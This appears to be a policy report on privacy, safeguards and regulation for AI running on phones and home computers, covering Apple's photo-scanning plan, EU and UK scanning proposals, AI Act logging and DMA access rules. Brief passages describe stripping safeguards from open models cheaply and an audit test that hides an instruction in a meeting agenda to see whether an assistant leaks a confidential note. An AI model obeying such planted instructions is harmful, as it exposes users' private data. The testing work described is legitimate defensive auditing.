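The need for such tests depends on what local models can do. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 were as capable as the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, just over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months in a ranking by users' votes.

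The main limit is the card's memory, about 29.8 gibibytes (GiB). Epoch AI set aside 6.6 GiB for the text the model is working on and 2 GiB for other software. At about half a byte per parameter, the rest can hold a model with around 40 billion parameters. Long chains of reasoning can need 15 GiB for the text alone, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. Developers of small models are also more likely to tune them to particular tests. For both reasons, the lag in real use may be longer than the estimate.

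Between January and May 2026, open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months, according to a newer figure from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The figure covers models of any size, including those that need servers. Epoch AI compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

If home computers lag the leading models by as much as they did in 2025, a good gaming computer in December 2026 can run models about as capable as the leading ones were six to twelve months earlier. Phones are further behind, since Apple's larger on-device model is half the size of the largest model that fits on the gaming computer's graphics card.

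The lag between leading models and those that run on home computers hardly matters for fraud and propaganda. Sokhansanj cites an experiment in which articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020, were as persuasive as real foreign propaganda. The lag matters more for rare but catastrophic harms, such as help making a biological weapon. If a leading model gains a dangerous ability, its provider can monitor who uses it, and governments have perhaps a year to prepare before models on home computers have the same ability. They may have less time with specialized models, which do not follow the general trend. Evo, a model that generates DNA sequences, has only 7 billion parameters and already runs on a high-end desktop. Sokhansanj knew of no case of anyone using generative AI to make a harmful biological or chemical material.

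### Safeguards before release

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not reduce users' privacy, because nobody has to monitor them. In May 2025, Sokhansanj tried a few prompts on several models. The cloud services refused requests for election disinformation, except for one that complied for American elections but not French ones. The local models mostly complied. The local models generally refused requests for violent content, but one whose safeguards had been removed did not. He does not present this as a rigorous test.

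Researchers have removed nearly all the safeguards from large open models for less than $200, with little effect on the models' abilities. Safeguards in an open model therefore protect ordinary users and discourage casual misuse, but they will not stop a determined person.

A developer should test what a model can do without its safeguards before deciding whether to release it, because the developer cannot recall a downloaded file. Testers can remove the safeguards in the laboratory and measure, for example, how much the model helps with a cyberattack. This testing does not reduce users' privacy. If the result is alarming, however, the developer's main option is to withhold the model, which also keeps it from doctors and lawyers who need to keep their data on their own machines.

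Developers also have to decide in advance which results would be alarming. A group of biological researchers promised to evaluate their AI models before release, but according to Sokhansanj they had not yet agreed on which capabilities would require an evaluation.

### Marks in generated images

An image generator can add a mark that software can detect but people cannot see. The risk to privacy depends on what the mark contains. A mark that only identifies the image as AI-generated reveals little about the user, but one that contains an account or device number would let investigators trace a fake photograph to its creator. It would also let a government find whoever made a cartoon of its president.

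Neither kind of mark is reliable against someone trying to avoid detection. AI tools can remove even marks designed to survive editing, and the user of an open-weight model can alter it so that it never adds one. A missing mark therefore doesn't show that content was made without AI. Sokhansanj opposes mandatory traceability because it would take away the anonymity that makes local AI valuable. He prefers voluntary standards, which could help journalists, for example, show where their pictures came from.

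Tracing content to a model is already hard. A report that Sokhansanj cites found incidents of generative AI use in 80% of the countries that held elections in 2024. Most of the models remained unidentified, except in a few cases where the creators disclosed using ChatGPT.

### Controls where the harm occurs

Most misuse can't hurt anyone until its results leave the computer. A fraudulent email goes through a mail provider, and the victim's money goes through a bank. Someone who designs a dangerous DNA sequence will often need a company to manufacture it. These businesses can check what reaches them without knowing whether a model was involved. Such checks expose little new information because the businesses already handle the email, payment or order, though stricter checks may require them to look more closely.

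These controls are also fallible. AI-written phishing emails have got past both rule-based and machine-learning filters. Lawmakers can also punish the act itself, whatever software the offender used. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) describes an agreement in June to criminalize new technological offenses and give prosecutors more time to bring cases.

But some misuse never reaches a business that could check it. Someone who generates images of child abuse and keeps them on a home computer does not deal with a bank or mail provider. End-to-end encryption also prevents a messaging company from checking what people send, because only the sender and recipient can read the messages. Software on the device could inspect such content, and Apple once planned to install some.

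### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would look for known images of child sexual abuse among photos on their way to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. Other companies already searched for such images on their servers. Apple wanted to do part of the work on the phone so that it would learn nothing about customers who had no such images. The plan had five steps:

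1. Child-protection organizations would turn known abuse images into hashes, short codes that represent the images. Unlike the cryptographic hashes in DP-3T, these were "perceptual" hashes, which stay the same when somebody resizes or slightly edits a picture.
2. Apple would encrypt the list of hashes and put it on every iPhone. The phone's owner could not read the list.
3. Before uploading a photo, the phone would calculate its hash and compare it with the list by a cryptographic method that hid the result from the phone itself. It would attach the encrypted result, called a safety voucher, to the photo.
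4. Apple's server could open the vouchers for matching photos only if an account had about 30 matches.
5. An Apple employee would then look at low-resolution copies of those photos. If they did show abuse, Apple would close the account and alert the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse for such reports.

Apple enforced the threshold with a form of secret sharing. It takes two points to determine a straight line, because infinitely many lines pass through any single point. Apple's design used a curve that takes 30 points to determine. Each matching photo gave the server one point, and 30 of them let the server work out the curve and the decryption key hidden in it.

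The threshold protected people from accidental matches. Suppose the software wrongly matched one innocent photo in a million. Someone with 100,000 photos would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match, but practically no chance of 30 if the errors were independent. They might not be, since people often take many similar pictures of the same thing.

Apple delayed the plan in September 2021 after protests from security researchers and privacy groups, and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023, Apple told a child-safety group that scanning for one type of content could lead to mass surveillance and to demands to search other kinds of content.

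Apple kept a separate feature called Communication Safety, which warns children about nude images. A reader quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) says this feature protects children from sending or receiving nudity, while scanning for abuse images is meant to catch adults who share them.

### What security researchers objected to

In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argue against client-side scanning, in which software checks content on the user's device. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the 2021 paper argues that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device.

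Their main concern was that the software would search for whatever was on the list. If a government had images of a banned protest added to it, the same code would find the protesters. Apple promised to refuse such demands and to use only hashes that organizations in at least two countries had supplied. It also planned to publish a code that people could use to check that their phone had the same list as everyone else's, but this check could not show what was on the list. Apple's scanner therefore could not meet the DP-3T team's standard of being technically incapable of any other use.

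The software could also make mistakes that no threshold would prevent. Within weeks of the announcement, outsiders found a version of Apple's hash program in the iPhone's software and produced innocent-looking images whose hashes matched those of unrelated pictures. An attacker might use such images to make somebody look guilty. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such images. Offenders who knew about the scanner could evade it by altering their files or turning off iCloud Photos.

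Apple had faced a similar risk of demands from other governments in 2020, when it refused to open background Bluetooth to France's centralized app.

### The case for scanning

A photograph of child abuse is evidence of a crime, and each new copy can harm the victim again. Image matching detects only pictures on a list of known images, and it does not require anyone to read a customer's messages. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such images, argued in November 2025 that the technology is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy.

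Encryption has made abuse images harder to detect. De Mello Barreto notes that Meta reports abuse images it finds on public Facebook pages but cannot look for them in WhatsApp messages, which it encrypts by default. Client-side scanning would let a company keep the encryption and still detect known images.

This is a serious argument, but it mostly concerns people who share old images. If somebody uses a local model to generate a new one, its hash will not be on any list. To detect it, the scanner would need a classifier that guesses what a picture shows. Assuming, for illustration, that people sent a billion images a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would raise 100,000 false alarms a day. Some would be private family pictures that a stranger would then have to look at. The user of an altered model could also avoid the scanner by running the model on a computer without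 one.

American law makes compulsory scanning difficult. Companies must report abuse images they find but do not have to look for them. De Mello Barreto explains that courts have upheld this rule because the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches restrains the government, not private companies. In one court's words, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". If a law forced Apple to scan phones, a court might treat the scan as a government search. But with only a duty to report, a company can avoid finding anything by choosing not to look or by moving its AI onto users' devices.

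### Proposals in Europe and the UK

In 2022, the European Commission proposed including encrypted messages in a law against child sexual abuse. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control". The EU currently allows companies to voluntarily scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted. Euronews reported the latest extension of this temporary regime in July in *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). According to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026), Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo do this scanning.

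Negotiators are trying to replace the temporary rules with permanent ones. By June 2026 they had provisionally agreed to exempt encrypted messages, which seemed to rule out client-side scanning. But a document leaked on December 1 shows that Ireland, which is leading the talks for the member states, has proposed dropping the explicit protection for encryption. The German Bar Association warns that companies might then be able to scan messages on people's devices before encrypting them. Companies would decide whether to scan, and users could not refuse.

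Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament wants to allow searches only of specific people and only with a judge's approval. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable, at least nine governments want companies to be able to search everyone's unencrypted messages for known and new images of child abuse and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Spain's representative defended broad scanning by pointing out that Spanish organizations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. Breyer (2026), a campaigner, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The next negotiation is due on December 8, 2026, but as of December 2 the two sides had not settled their main differences.

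The UK government wants phones to block nude images rather than report them. In June 2026, it gave Apple and Google three months to stop children from taking, sending or viewing nude images on their devices. The companies made some changes, but in September the government decided they were not enough and promised a law. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), the filter would be on by default and cover the camera and other companies' apps. Adults would have to prove their age to turn it off. The government has not given a date for the law and may reconsider if the companies act first.

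The department cites IWF figures to support its case. Children reported 19 cases of sexual extortion to one of the charity's services in 2022 and 394 in 2025, though some of that increase may reflect wider awareness of the service. In 2024, 91% of the charity's reports of online child sexual abuse included images that children had taken of themselves, so a filter in the camera could stop some of these images from being taken.

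A filter that only blocks images is much less intrusive than Apple's 2021 plan, because it can work without telling anybody what it found. Google's SafetyCore already classifies images on the phone this way. But adults would lose some anonymity by proving their age, and the filter could mistakenly stop a teenager from sending a doctor a photo of a rash. *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that privacy experts object to the UK plan because it requires on-device scanning. A later government could order the filter to report what it found, and the companies would already have installed most of the software needed.

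## What records must on-device AI keep, and who may inspect them?

A phone can also keep a record of what its AI does without sending it to anyone. That record could later help establish what went wrong, if someone is required to keep it and someone else is entitled to read it. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on both, but they work better for AI that runs on a company's server than for AI that runs on a customer's phone.

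### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

The Act's logging rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants, grades students or scores creditworthiness, and some AI in products like medical devices. Summarizing notifications is not listed as high-risk, so the rules would not have covered Apple's false headlines. The rules divide logging duties between the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, an organization that uses it.

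*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events to log.

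Article 19, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep these logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same condition for deployers. After a system is sold, the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect data on how it performs, and the Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

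| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's lifetime |
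| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if it is a widespread infringement or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |

The logging duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a July amendment postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

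The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 but not Articles 72 and 73. Incident reporting therefore starts on August 2, 2026, according to *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The reporting requirement will probably have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed.

### Who controls a log on a customer's phone?

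Suppose a lender's app scores customers' creditworthiness on their own phones, so their bank statements never leave the device. The app also logs each score and the main reasons for it. The lender refuses a loan to one customer, Ana, who suspects the model mishandled her foreign income. By the time she asks for the log, she has replaced her phone and the log is gone.

Whether the lender broke the rules would depend on the meaning of "control", which the Act does not define. If control means being able to read the log, the lender had no control and no duty to keep anything. Any company could then escape the duty by designing its app so that the company never receives the logs. If control means deciding what the software records and when it deletes the record, the lender controlled the logs on every customer's phone, even though it had never seen them.

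The broader meaning makes more sense for storage, because the lender can program its app to keep logs for six months without reading them. But the lender cannot stop Ana from deleting the app or losing the phone. Ana has no duty to keep the log either, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity". If a recruiter ranks applicants with a model on a company laptop, however, the company is the deployer, and its IT department can usually copy the log.

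Incident reporting has a similar gap, since the 15 days begin only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. Ana does not have to tell anyone, and the lender may not realize that the same mistake has occurred on a hundred other phones. Article 72 should help, because it requires the provider to look for problems, but it gives the provider a lot of freedom over where to look. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

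Evidence can also disappear during an investigation. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An automatic update could also alter the system and affect that evaluation. Google's AICore, for example, keeps an old model for no more than three days after an update.

The July amendment gave the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole authority over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Google's own features built on Gemini Nano appear to qualify. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, order it to explain and give access to its system, appoint outside auditors, and make it retain data. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company refuses to cooperate.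 It may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, whereas Singapore's contact-tracing data initially had no such limit.

It is unclear whether an order to retain data could require Google to change its software so that phones keep people's summaries. Google could presumably make that change with an update, but the amendment also states that the AI Act does not affect the EU's main privacy laws.

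### Is Apple's model a systemic risk?

Apple's summaries might still come under stricter rules if the model behind them posed a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, and track and report serious incidents, even if the model isn't part of a high-risk system. According to The Decoder, AI Forensics suggested that Apple's on-device model could qualify because it reaches so many people.

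The Act presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate for language models is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 3 billion parameters would need about 560 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than developers normally use for small models. Counting the computation done by any larger models that helped train it would raise the total, but Apple's model very probably does not meet this test by itself.

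The Commission can also designate a model by decision, and AI Forensics has a better argument here. One criterion is the number of users, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. App developers can build on Apple's model, so it may well reach that number. But the Act defines systemic risk in terms of capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive factors.

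A 3-billion-parameter model that guesses at pronouns is far less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission could still designate it, because the Act lets it consider equivalent "impact" as well as capabilities. But the category is a poor fit for a weak model whose small errors reach many people.

The Decoder also noted that Apple had not signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and was benefiting from a two-year transition period, which covers models on the market before August 2, 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that newer models must comply from release, and that the Commission can demand information and access to models from August 2, 2026. Apple released a new generation in September 2026, so the transition period probably no longer covers the model on current iPhones. The Commission could therefore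 ask how Apple trained and tested it.

### Permission to read the phone

A company that collects more data to fill these gaps must comply with two European privacy rules. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners, it needs the user's consent to store information on a device or to read information already there. The two exceptions are for transmitting a communication and for whatever is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested.

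The consent rule covers all information, personal or not. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, confirmed in 2024 guidance that the rule also applies when software computes a result on the phone and sends it to a server. So even a noisy total like those Google computes in trusted execution environments generally requires consent from the people whose phones contribute to it.

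The consent rule has no exception for the duty to monitor a high-risk system. On a strict reading, the lender in the example could collect performance data only from customers who agreed, and they might differ from those who refused. The conflict between monitoring and consent is limited because Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the risk, and the lender can also use laboratory tests and complaints. Even storing the log on Ana's phone could require her consent. The lender could reasonably argue that a log required by law is a necessary part of the service she requested, but this argument is much weaker for uploading the log.

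Checking for bias is harder still when it involves data about ethnicity, health or religion, which the GDPR specially protects. The July amendment lets companies use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if invented or anonymized data would not be enough. They must also strictly control access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A company that wanted to repeat the AI Forensics tests on real messages would first have to explain why invented ones were not enough.

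Regulators' demands can seem contradictory. *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* (Hahn and Alva, 2026) describes how privacy regulators in several countries are applying existing data-minimization duties to AI. The regulators also want organizations to test whether they can reconstruct what data an AI agent accessed, which tools it used, and why. A company that stored enough to answer those questions for every user would have a large collection of sensitive data. It could avoid this by leaving each record on the user's device and setting conditions for opening it.

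### The recorder in an automated car

United Nations Regulation 157 already requires such a record in some cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane and drive it without the driver's constant attention, mainly on motorways. Cars with these systems must have a data storage system for automated driving, so that investigators can tell after a crash whether the driver or the automated system was in control. This is separate from the recorder that stores a car's speed and braking for the few seconds around a crash.

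The system makes an entry when, for example:

- someone turns automated driving on or off, or the driver overrides it
- the car asks the driver to take over
- the car begins or ends an emergency maneuver
- the car detects a collision or a serious failure

Each entry contains the type of event, the reason where relevant, the date, and the time to within a second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version. The regulation does not require the system to store the car's location, camera images, conversations or the driver's identity.

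Suppose the record shows that the driver turned the system on at 13:40:02, that the car prompted the driver to take over at 14:05:03 because of an unplanned event, and that it detected a collision at 14:05:10. An investigator can conclude that the driver had seven seconds' warning. The record does not show what the cameras captured, so the investigator cannot tell from it whether the car should have detected the obstacle earlier.

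The data must survive a crash, and the manufacturer must protect it against tampering and make it readable through a standard connection. When the memory is full, the newest entry replaces the oldest. A note in the regulation suggests that 2,500 entries would cover about six months of use.

Under the UN regulation, national law determines who may read the data. In Germany, authorities that deal with traffic offenses may request it, and the car's owner must arrange for it to be sent to people who need it for a legal claim after an accident. German law normally requires deletion after six months, or three years if the car was in an accident. It also requires the car to record its position when control changes between the driver and the system, a detail the UN regulation left out. A country that adopted a minimal record for phones could add to it in the same way.

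### A similar record for a phone

A record for a phone assistant could follow the same pattern:

| Recorded in the car | Possible equivalent on the phone |
|---|---|
| Turning the system on or off | Turning an AI feature on or off |
| A request for the driver to take over, with the reason | A refusal or a transfer to the cloud, with the reason |
| The driver overriding the system | The user canceling or undoing the assistant's action |
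| The software version | The versions of the model and the operating system |
| No location or camera images | No messages or summaries |

Such a record would work best for assistants that act for the user. If an email goes to the wrong person, the record could show whether the user or the assistant sent it, just as the car's record shows who was driving. It would be less useful for a false summary, because it would prove only that a certain model version wrote something at a certain time. The phone could offer to save the messages and the summary when the user reports an error, but the user would have to notice the error first, and a false summary is much easier to miss than a car crash.

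Keeping the record on the phone protects it from the company but not from somebody who has the phone. Chung and Badhe point out that an abusive partner with access to a shared device could search an assistant's history, and that a court could force a journalist or doctor to open theirs. The owner should therefore be able to delete the record. But that would make the record nearly useless against deliberate misuse, since a fraudster would delete it.

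Phones already contain traces that an investigator can use, although nobody designed them for this. The blog post *Exploring Apple Intelligence Artifacts in iOS* examines the complete file system of an iPhone 15 from a 2026 forensics competition. Apple Intelligence databases on the phone contained a home address with coordinates, contact details, and more than a thousand entries that seemed to link people, messages and other items. One entry referred to text messages exchanged with a particular phone number but did not include their content, which was in the phone's ordinary message database.

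The timestamps in these databases could mislead an investigator. The messages in question ran from November 4 to December 4, 2025, but the entry's timestamp, on December 1, matched none of them. It probably recorded when the phone had last updated the database. With a system like the one in cars, an investigator would know what each timestamp meant.

### How to grade a privacy claim

A record on the phone protects privacy only if the phone works as the company says. Chung and Badhe's method for checking such claims begins with one task and maps all the data, tools and connections it involves. Their example is an assistant that prepares its user for a work meeting and can draft an email afterward. It could violate the user's privacy in six ways, even if the model never left the device:

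| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Access expansion | The assistant searches personal mail that the task does not require |
| Context collapse | A remark from a family chat affects the tone of a work email |
| Inference amplification | It combines calendar entries and works out that a colleague is ill |
| Persistence | It keeps that conclusion after the meeting |
| Actionable disclosure | It puts the conclusion in an email to a client |
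| Governance drift | An update gives it access to more data without a new review |

They propose testing an assistant with planted data. The auditor puts one code word in the meeting folder and another in personal mail, beside an invented note about medical leave. The assistant fails if the second code word or the leave appears in its draft. Twelve runs without a leak are still inconclusive unless the auditor decided beforehand what the runs had to cover and repeats them after updates. The auditor can also hide in the agenda an instruction to send a confidential note to an outsider, and check whether the assistant obeys.

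They also grade the evidence for each claim:

- **E1:** a statement of policy, such as a promise not to keep requests
- **E2:** a description of the feature's design, or settings and code that outsiders can inspect
- **E3:** a record of what the system did, or a completed evaluation of limited scope
- **E4:** a full set of tests that includes attempts to make the protection fail and is repeated after changes

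Chung and Badhe applied the method to public documents about four products. One, Microsoft Recall, regularly saves screenshots on a Windows computer so the user can search them later. They rated five kinds of protection for each product from 0 to 3. They gave a 0 only with proof that the protection was missing, a 1 for a general control, a 2 for a control specific to the feature, and a 3 for an enforced and tested control. They wrote "undetermined" where the documents left an important point open.

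| Protection | Apple's on-device model for developers | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's AICore | Microsoft Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the data used | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separation of contexts and limits on inference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory and deletion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Control and notice of actions and transfers | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
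| Accountability and review of changes | Undetermined | 1 | Undetermined | 1 |

The documents showed some basic boundaries. For example, AICore isolates each request, and Recall lets users exclude particular apps and websites. But the documents did not show that any of the four products takes only the data a task requires, or that users always get proper notice when the AI calls a tool or sends data elsewhere. No product got a 3, because the public evidence did not include the necessary tests.

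The scores are a poor way to rank the products. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Microsoft's Recall have identical scores, yet Apple promises that its service keeps nothing after answering a request, while Recall is designed to keep pictures of what its user does. Recall received a 2 for memory because Microsoft documents what it stores and for how long.

One of the two authors and a Google colleague scored the products separately and agreed on 19 of 20 ratings. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the author had designed the scale and three of the five rows had no variation. They disagreed only about accountability for Google's own AICore, where the final table uses the colleague's stricter "undetermined" instead of the author's 1. The rating of Apple's on-device model covers the interface Apple announced in 2025, not later additions.

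### Checking Apple's servers

Private Cloud Compute was the only one of the four products with any E3 evidence, an accounting firm's examination of how Apple sets up the servers. Apple has also made it possible for outsiders to check the software themselves:

1. Apple adds a cryptographic fingerprint of each server release to a public log, like the one that Google uses for Recorder.
2. Before a phone sends a request, it obtains an attestation of the software that the servers are running and checks that the fingerprint is in the log.
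3. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.
4. Researchers download the release and confirm that it has the same fingerprint. They can then run it on a Mac in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, send it test requests, and look for leaks.

Apple has published the source code of some security components and offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. One of these components filters the diagnostic logs that leave the servers to keep error messages from accidentally revealing what a user wrote.

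Chung and Badhe grade the research environment as E2 until somebody uses it to run an experiment and publishes the result. They also found that the service can store an encrypted working memory between requests during a longer conversation, which complicates the promise to keep nothing. Apple's servers cannot read this memory without keys from the user's device, but an auditor should still list it as stored data.

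Once Apple's software is public, researchers can check it without Apple's cooperation, but they cannot see how the company makes decisions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors of the most advanced AI developers need secure access to internal records, models and staff. They define four levels of assurance. Today's best audits reach only the first, and the two highest are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the system changes, which would be sensible for on-device models that change several times a year.

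### The contact-tracing data in Android's log

GAEN shows that a good design is not enough evidence that a system is private. Cryptographers had examined the protocol in public for months, and the operating system was supposed to keep other apps from reading the identifiers a phone had collected.

In February 2021, researchers at AppCensus, a company that tests app privacy, told Google that Android phones were also writing the identifiers to the system log, which developers use to diagnose faults. The log contained the identifiers a phone had broadcast and those it had received from other phones. Ordinary apps could not read it, but many apps preinstalled by manufacturers could, for example to collect crash reports.

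Anyone with a copy of the log could compare it with the published keys of infected users. A match with the phone's own identifiers would show that its owner had tested positive, and a match with identifiers received from other phones would show that the owner had been near an infected person. Vaudenay had warned about this kind of tracking, but here it required no Bluetooth receiver. The news site The Markup reported the problem in April 2021. Google said it was releasing a fix and had no indication that anyone had misused the data.

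The researchers found this flaw by checking what real phones recorded. Studying the protocol could not have revealed it, because the protocol did not include the log. On Chung and Badhe's scale, the published design was E2 evidence that the identifiers were private, and the log's contents were E3 evidence that they were not. An event record for on-device AI would need the same kind of test, since other software might be able to read that log too.

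## Who sets the terms for AI on phones today?

Google could fix the leak in Android's log because it makes Android. The makers of phone operating systems decide even more about AI than they did about contact tracing, because an assistant is useful only if it can see what is on the phone and act on it. The European Union can now overrule some of their decisions under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and in July 2026 the European Commission used the DMA to open Android to rival assistants.

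### What the owner of the operating system decides

The first example below comes from the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a guide to the July decision. The others describe what Apple and Google have documented or done.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Which apps may read or operate other apps | Android's Computer Control, which lets an assistant work inside other apps, is reserved for Google's services, such as Gemini |
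| Which model comes with the phone | Google supplies Gemini Nano, and Apple supplies its own models |
| What developers may do with the model | Apple's guardrails screen the prompts and answers of other companies' apps |
| What the phone records | Google's AICore stores no requests or answers, and Apple's exportable report leaves out the local model's work |
| When a feature changes or ends | Apple suspended news summaries in January 2025, and developers cannot keep their apps on an old version of its model |

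Apple (2026) defends this control in a submission to the Commission about Android. It argues that only the operating system can enforce limits across the whole phone, for example by restricting what content reaches each app and excluding sensitive screens from capture. Chung and Badhe point out how much users must then trust the maker, since a malicious one could read local files, ship a hostile update, and forge the evidence that users see. Their audit method therefore assumes that the maker is not deliberately stealing data, and checks its defaults, data routes and updates for any problem short of deliberate theft.

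### The Android decision

The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the Commission has designated. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give other companies free and effective access to the operating-system features that its own services use. The Commission opened proceedings on Android in January 2026, published draft measures in April, and adopted the final ones on July 16. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android phones. The Commission found that many of the features an assistant needs were available almost exclusively to Gemini.

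The decision covers 11 features. Google may require certification for five of them.

| Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press of the home button or navigation handle | Open when the user presses it | No |
| Always-on hotword | Respond to its own wake word, even when the display is off | No |
| Centralized access to app data | Search data stored on the phone by many apps, if the apps and the user share it | Yes |
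| Context-aware intelligence | Use things like location and screen contents to make unprompted suggestions | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured on-device integration | Do tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a separate window by imitating the user | Yes |
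| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| System-level on-device models | Use built-in models such as Gemini Nano on equal terms with Google's services | No |
| On-device model implementation | Install its own model and share it with other apps | No |
| Background execution | Keep working when the user is doing something else | No |

One of the Commission's examples shows why access and privacy are hard to separate. Someone's partner texts to ask about a flight, and the assistant displays the flight number from an email. To do that, it has to read both the message and the email.

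The main safeguard is consent, with users deciding which assistants to install and which features each one may use. Data-protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, also apply. For the five restricted features, Google may set objective conditions on privacy, security and integrity, and either Google or an independent body will certify that an assistant meets them.

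Google has to meet these deadlines:

- **February 1, 2027:** publish draft certification terms for comment.
- **May 1, 2027:** publish the final terms and start accepting applications, with a decision on each within four weeks.
- **August 1, 2027:** provide the features, at the latest, in Android 18.
- **August 1, 2028:** let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, in Android 19.

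The access must be free and work on other manufacturers' Android phones too. When Google's own services gain a new function within one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the measures are legally binding, but this kind of proceeding cannot lead to a fine because it clarifies a duty and does not determine whether Google has broken it.

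Google has appealed to the EU's General Court. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that the company believes the Android order and a separate one on sharing search data would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks. On December 4, Bologa (2026) noted in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* that the first deadline still stands.

### Apple holds back Siri AI

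The same law covers the iPhone. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court upheld Apple's designation as a gatekeeper for iOS in July 2026 and ruled Apple's challenge to the interoperability duty inadmissible. FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026), by a free-software group that supported the Commission in court, notes that Apple can still appeal and has a second case pending. That case concerns a March 2025 decision that requires Apple to let other companies' products, such as watches and headphones, work properly with iPhones.

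The Commission has not issued a decision on iPhone AI like the one it issued for Android, but the dispute has already affected users. On June 8, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with iOS 27, though it would be available there on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. Apple said that if it launched Siri AI on iPhones, regulators would make it immediately give any other assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their apps.

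Apple had proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, which it would introduce over 18 months. Under the general design Apple describes in its submission on Android, a rival assistant sends a request to an agent inside the operating system. The agent checks the request and carries it out, so the rival never gets direct access to the phone. Like GAEN, this could protect users well, but it would limit other companies to whatever Apple's software allowed.

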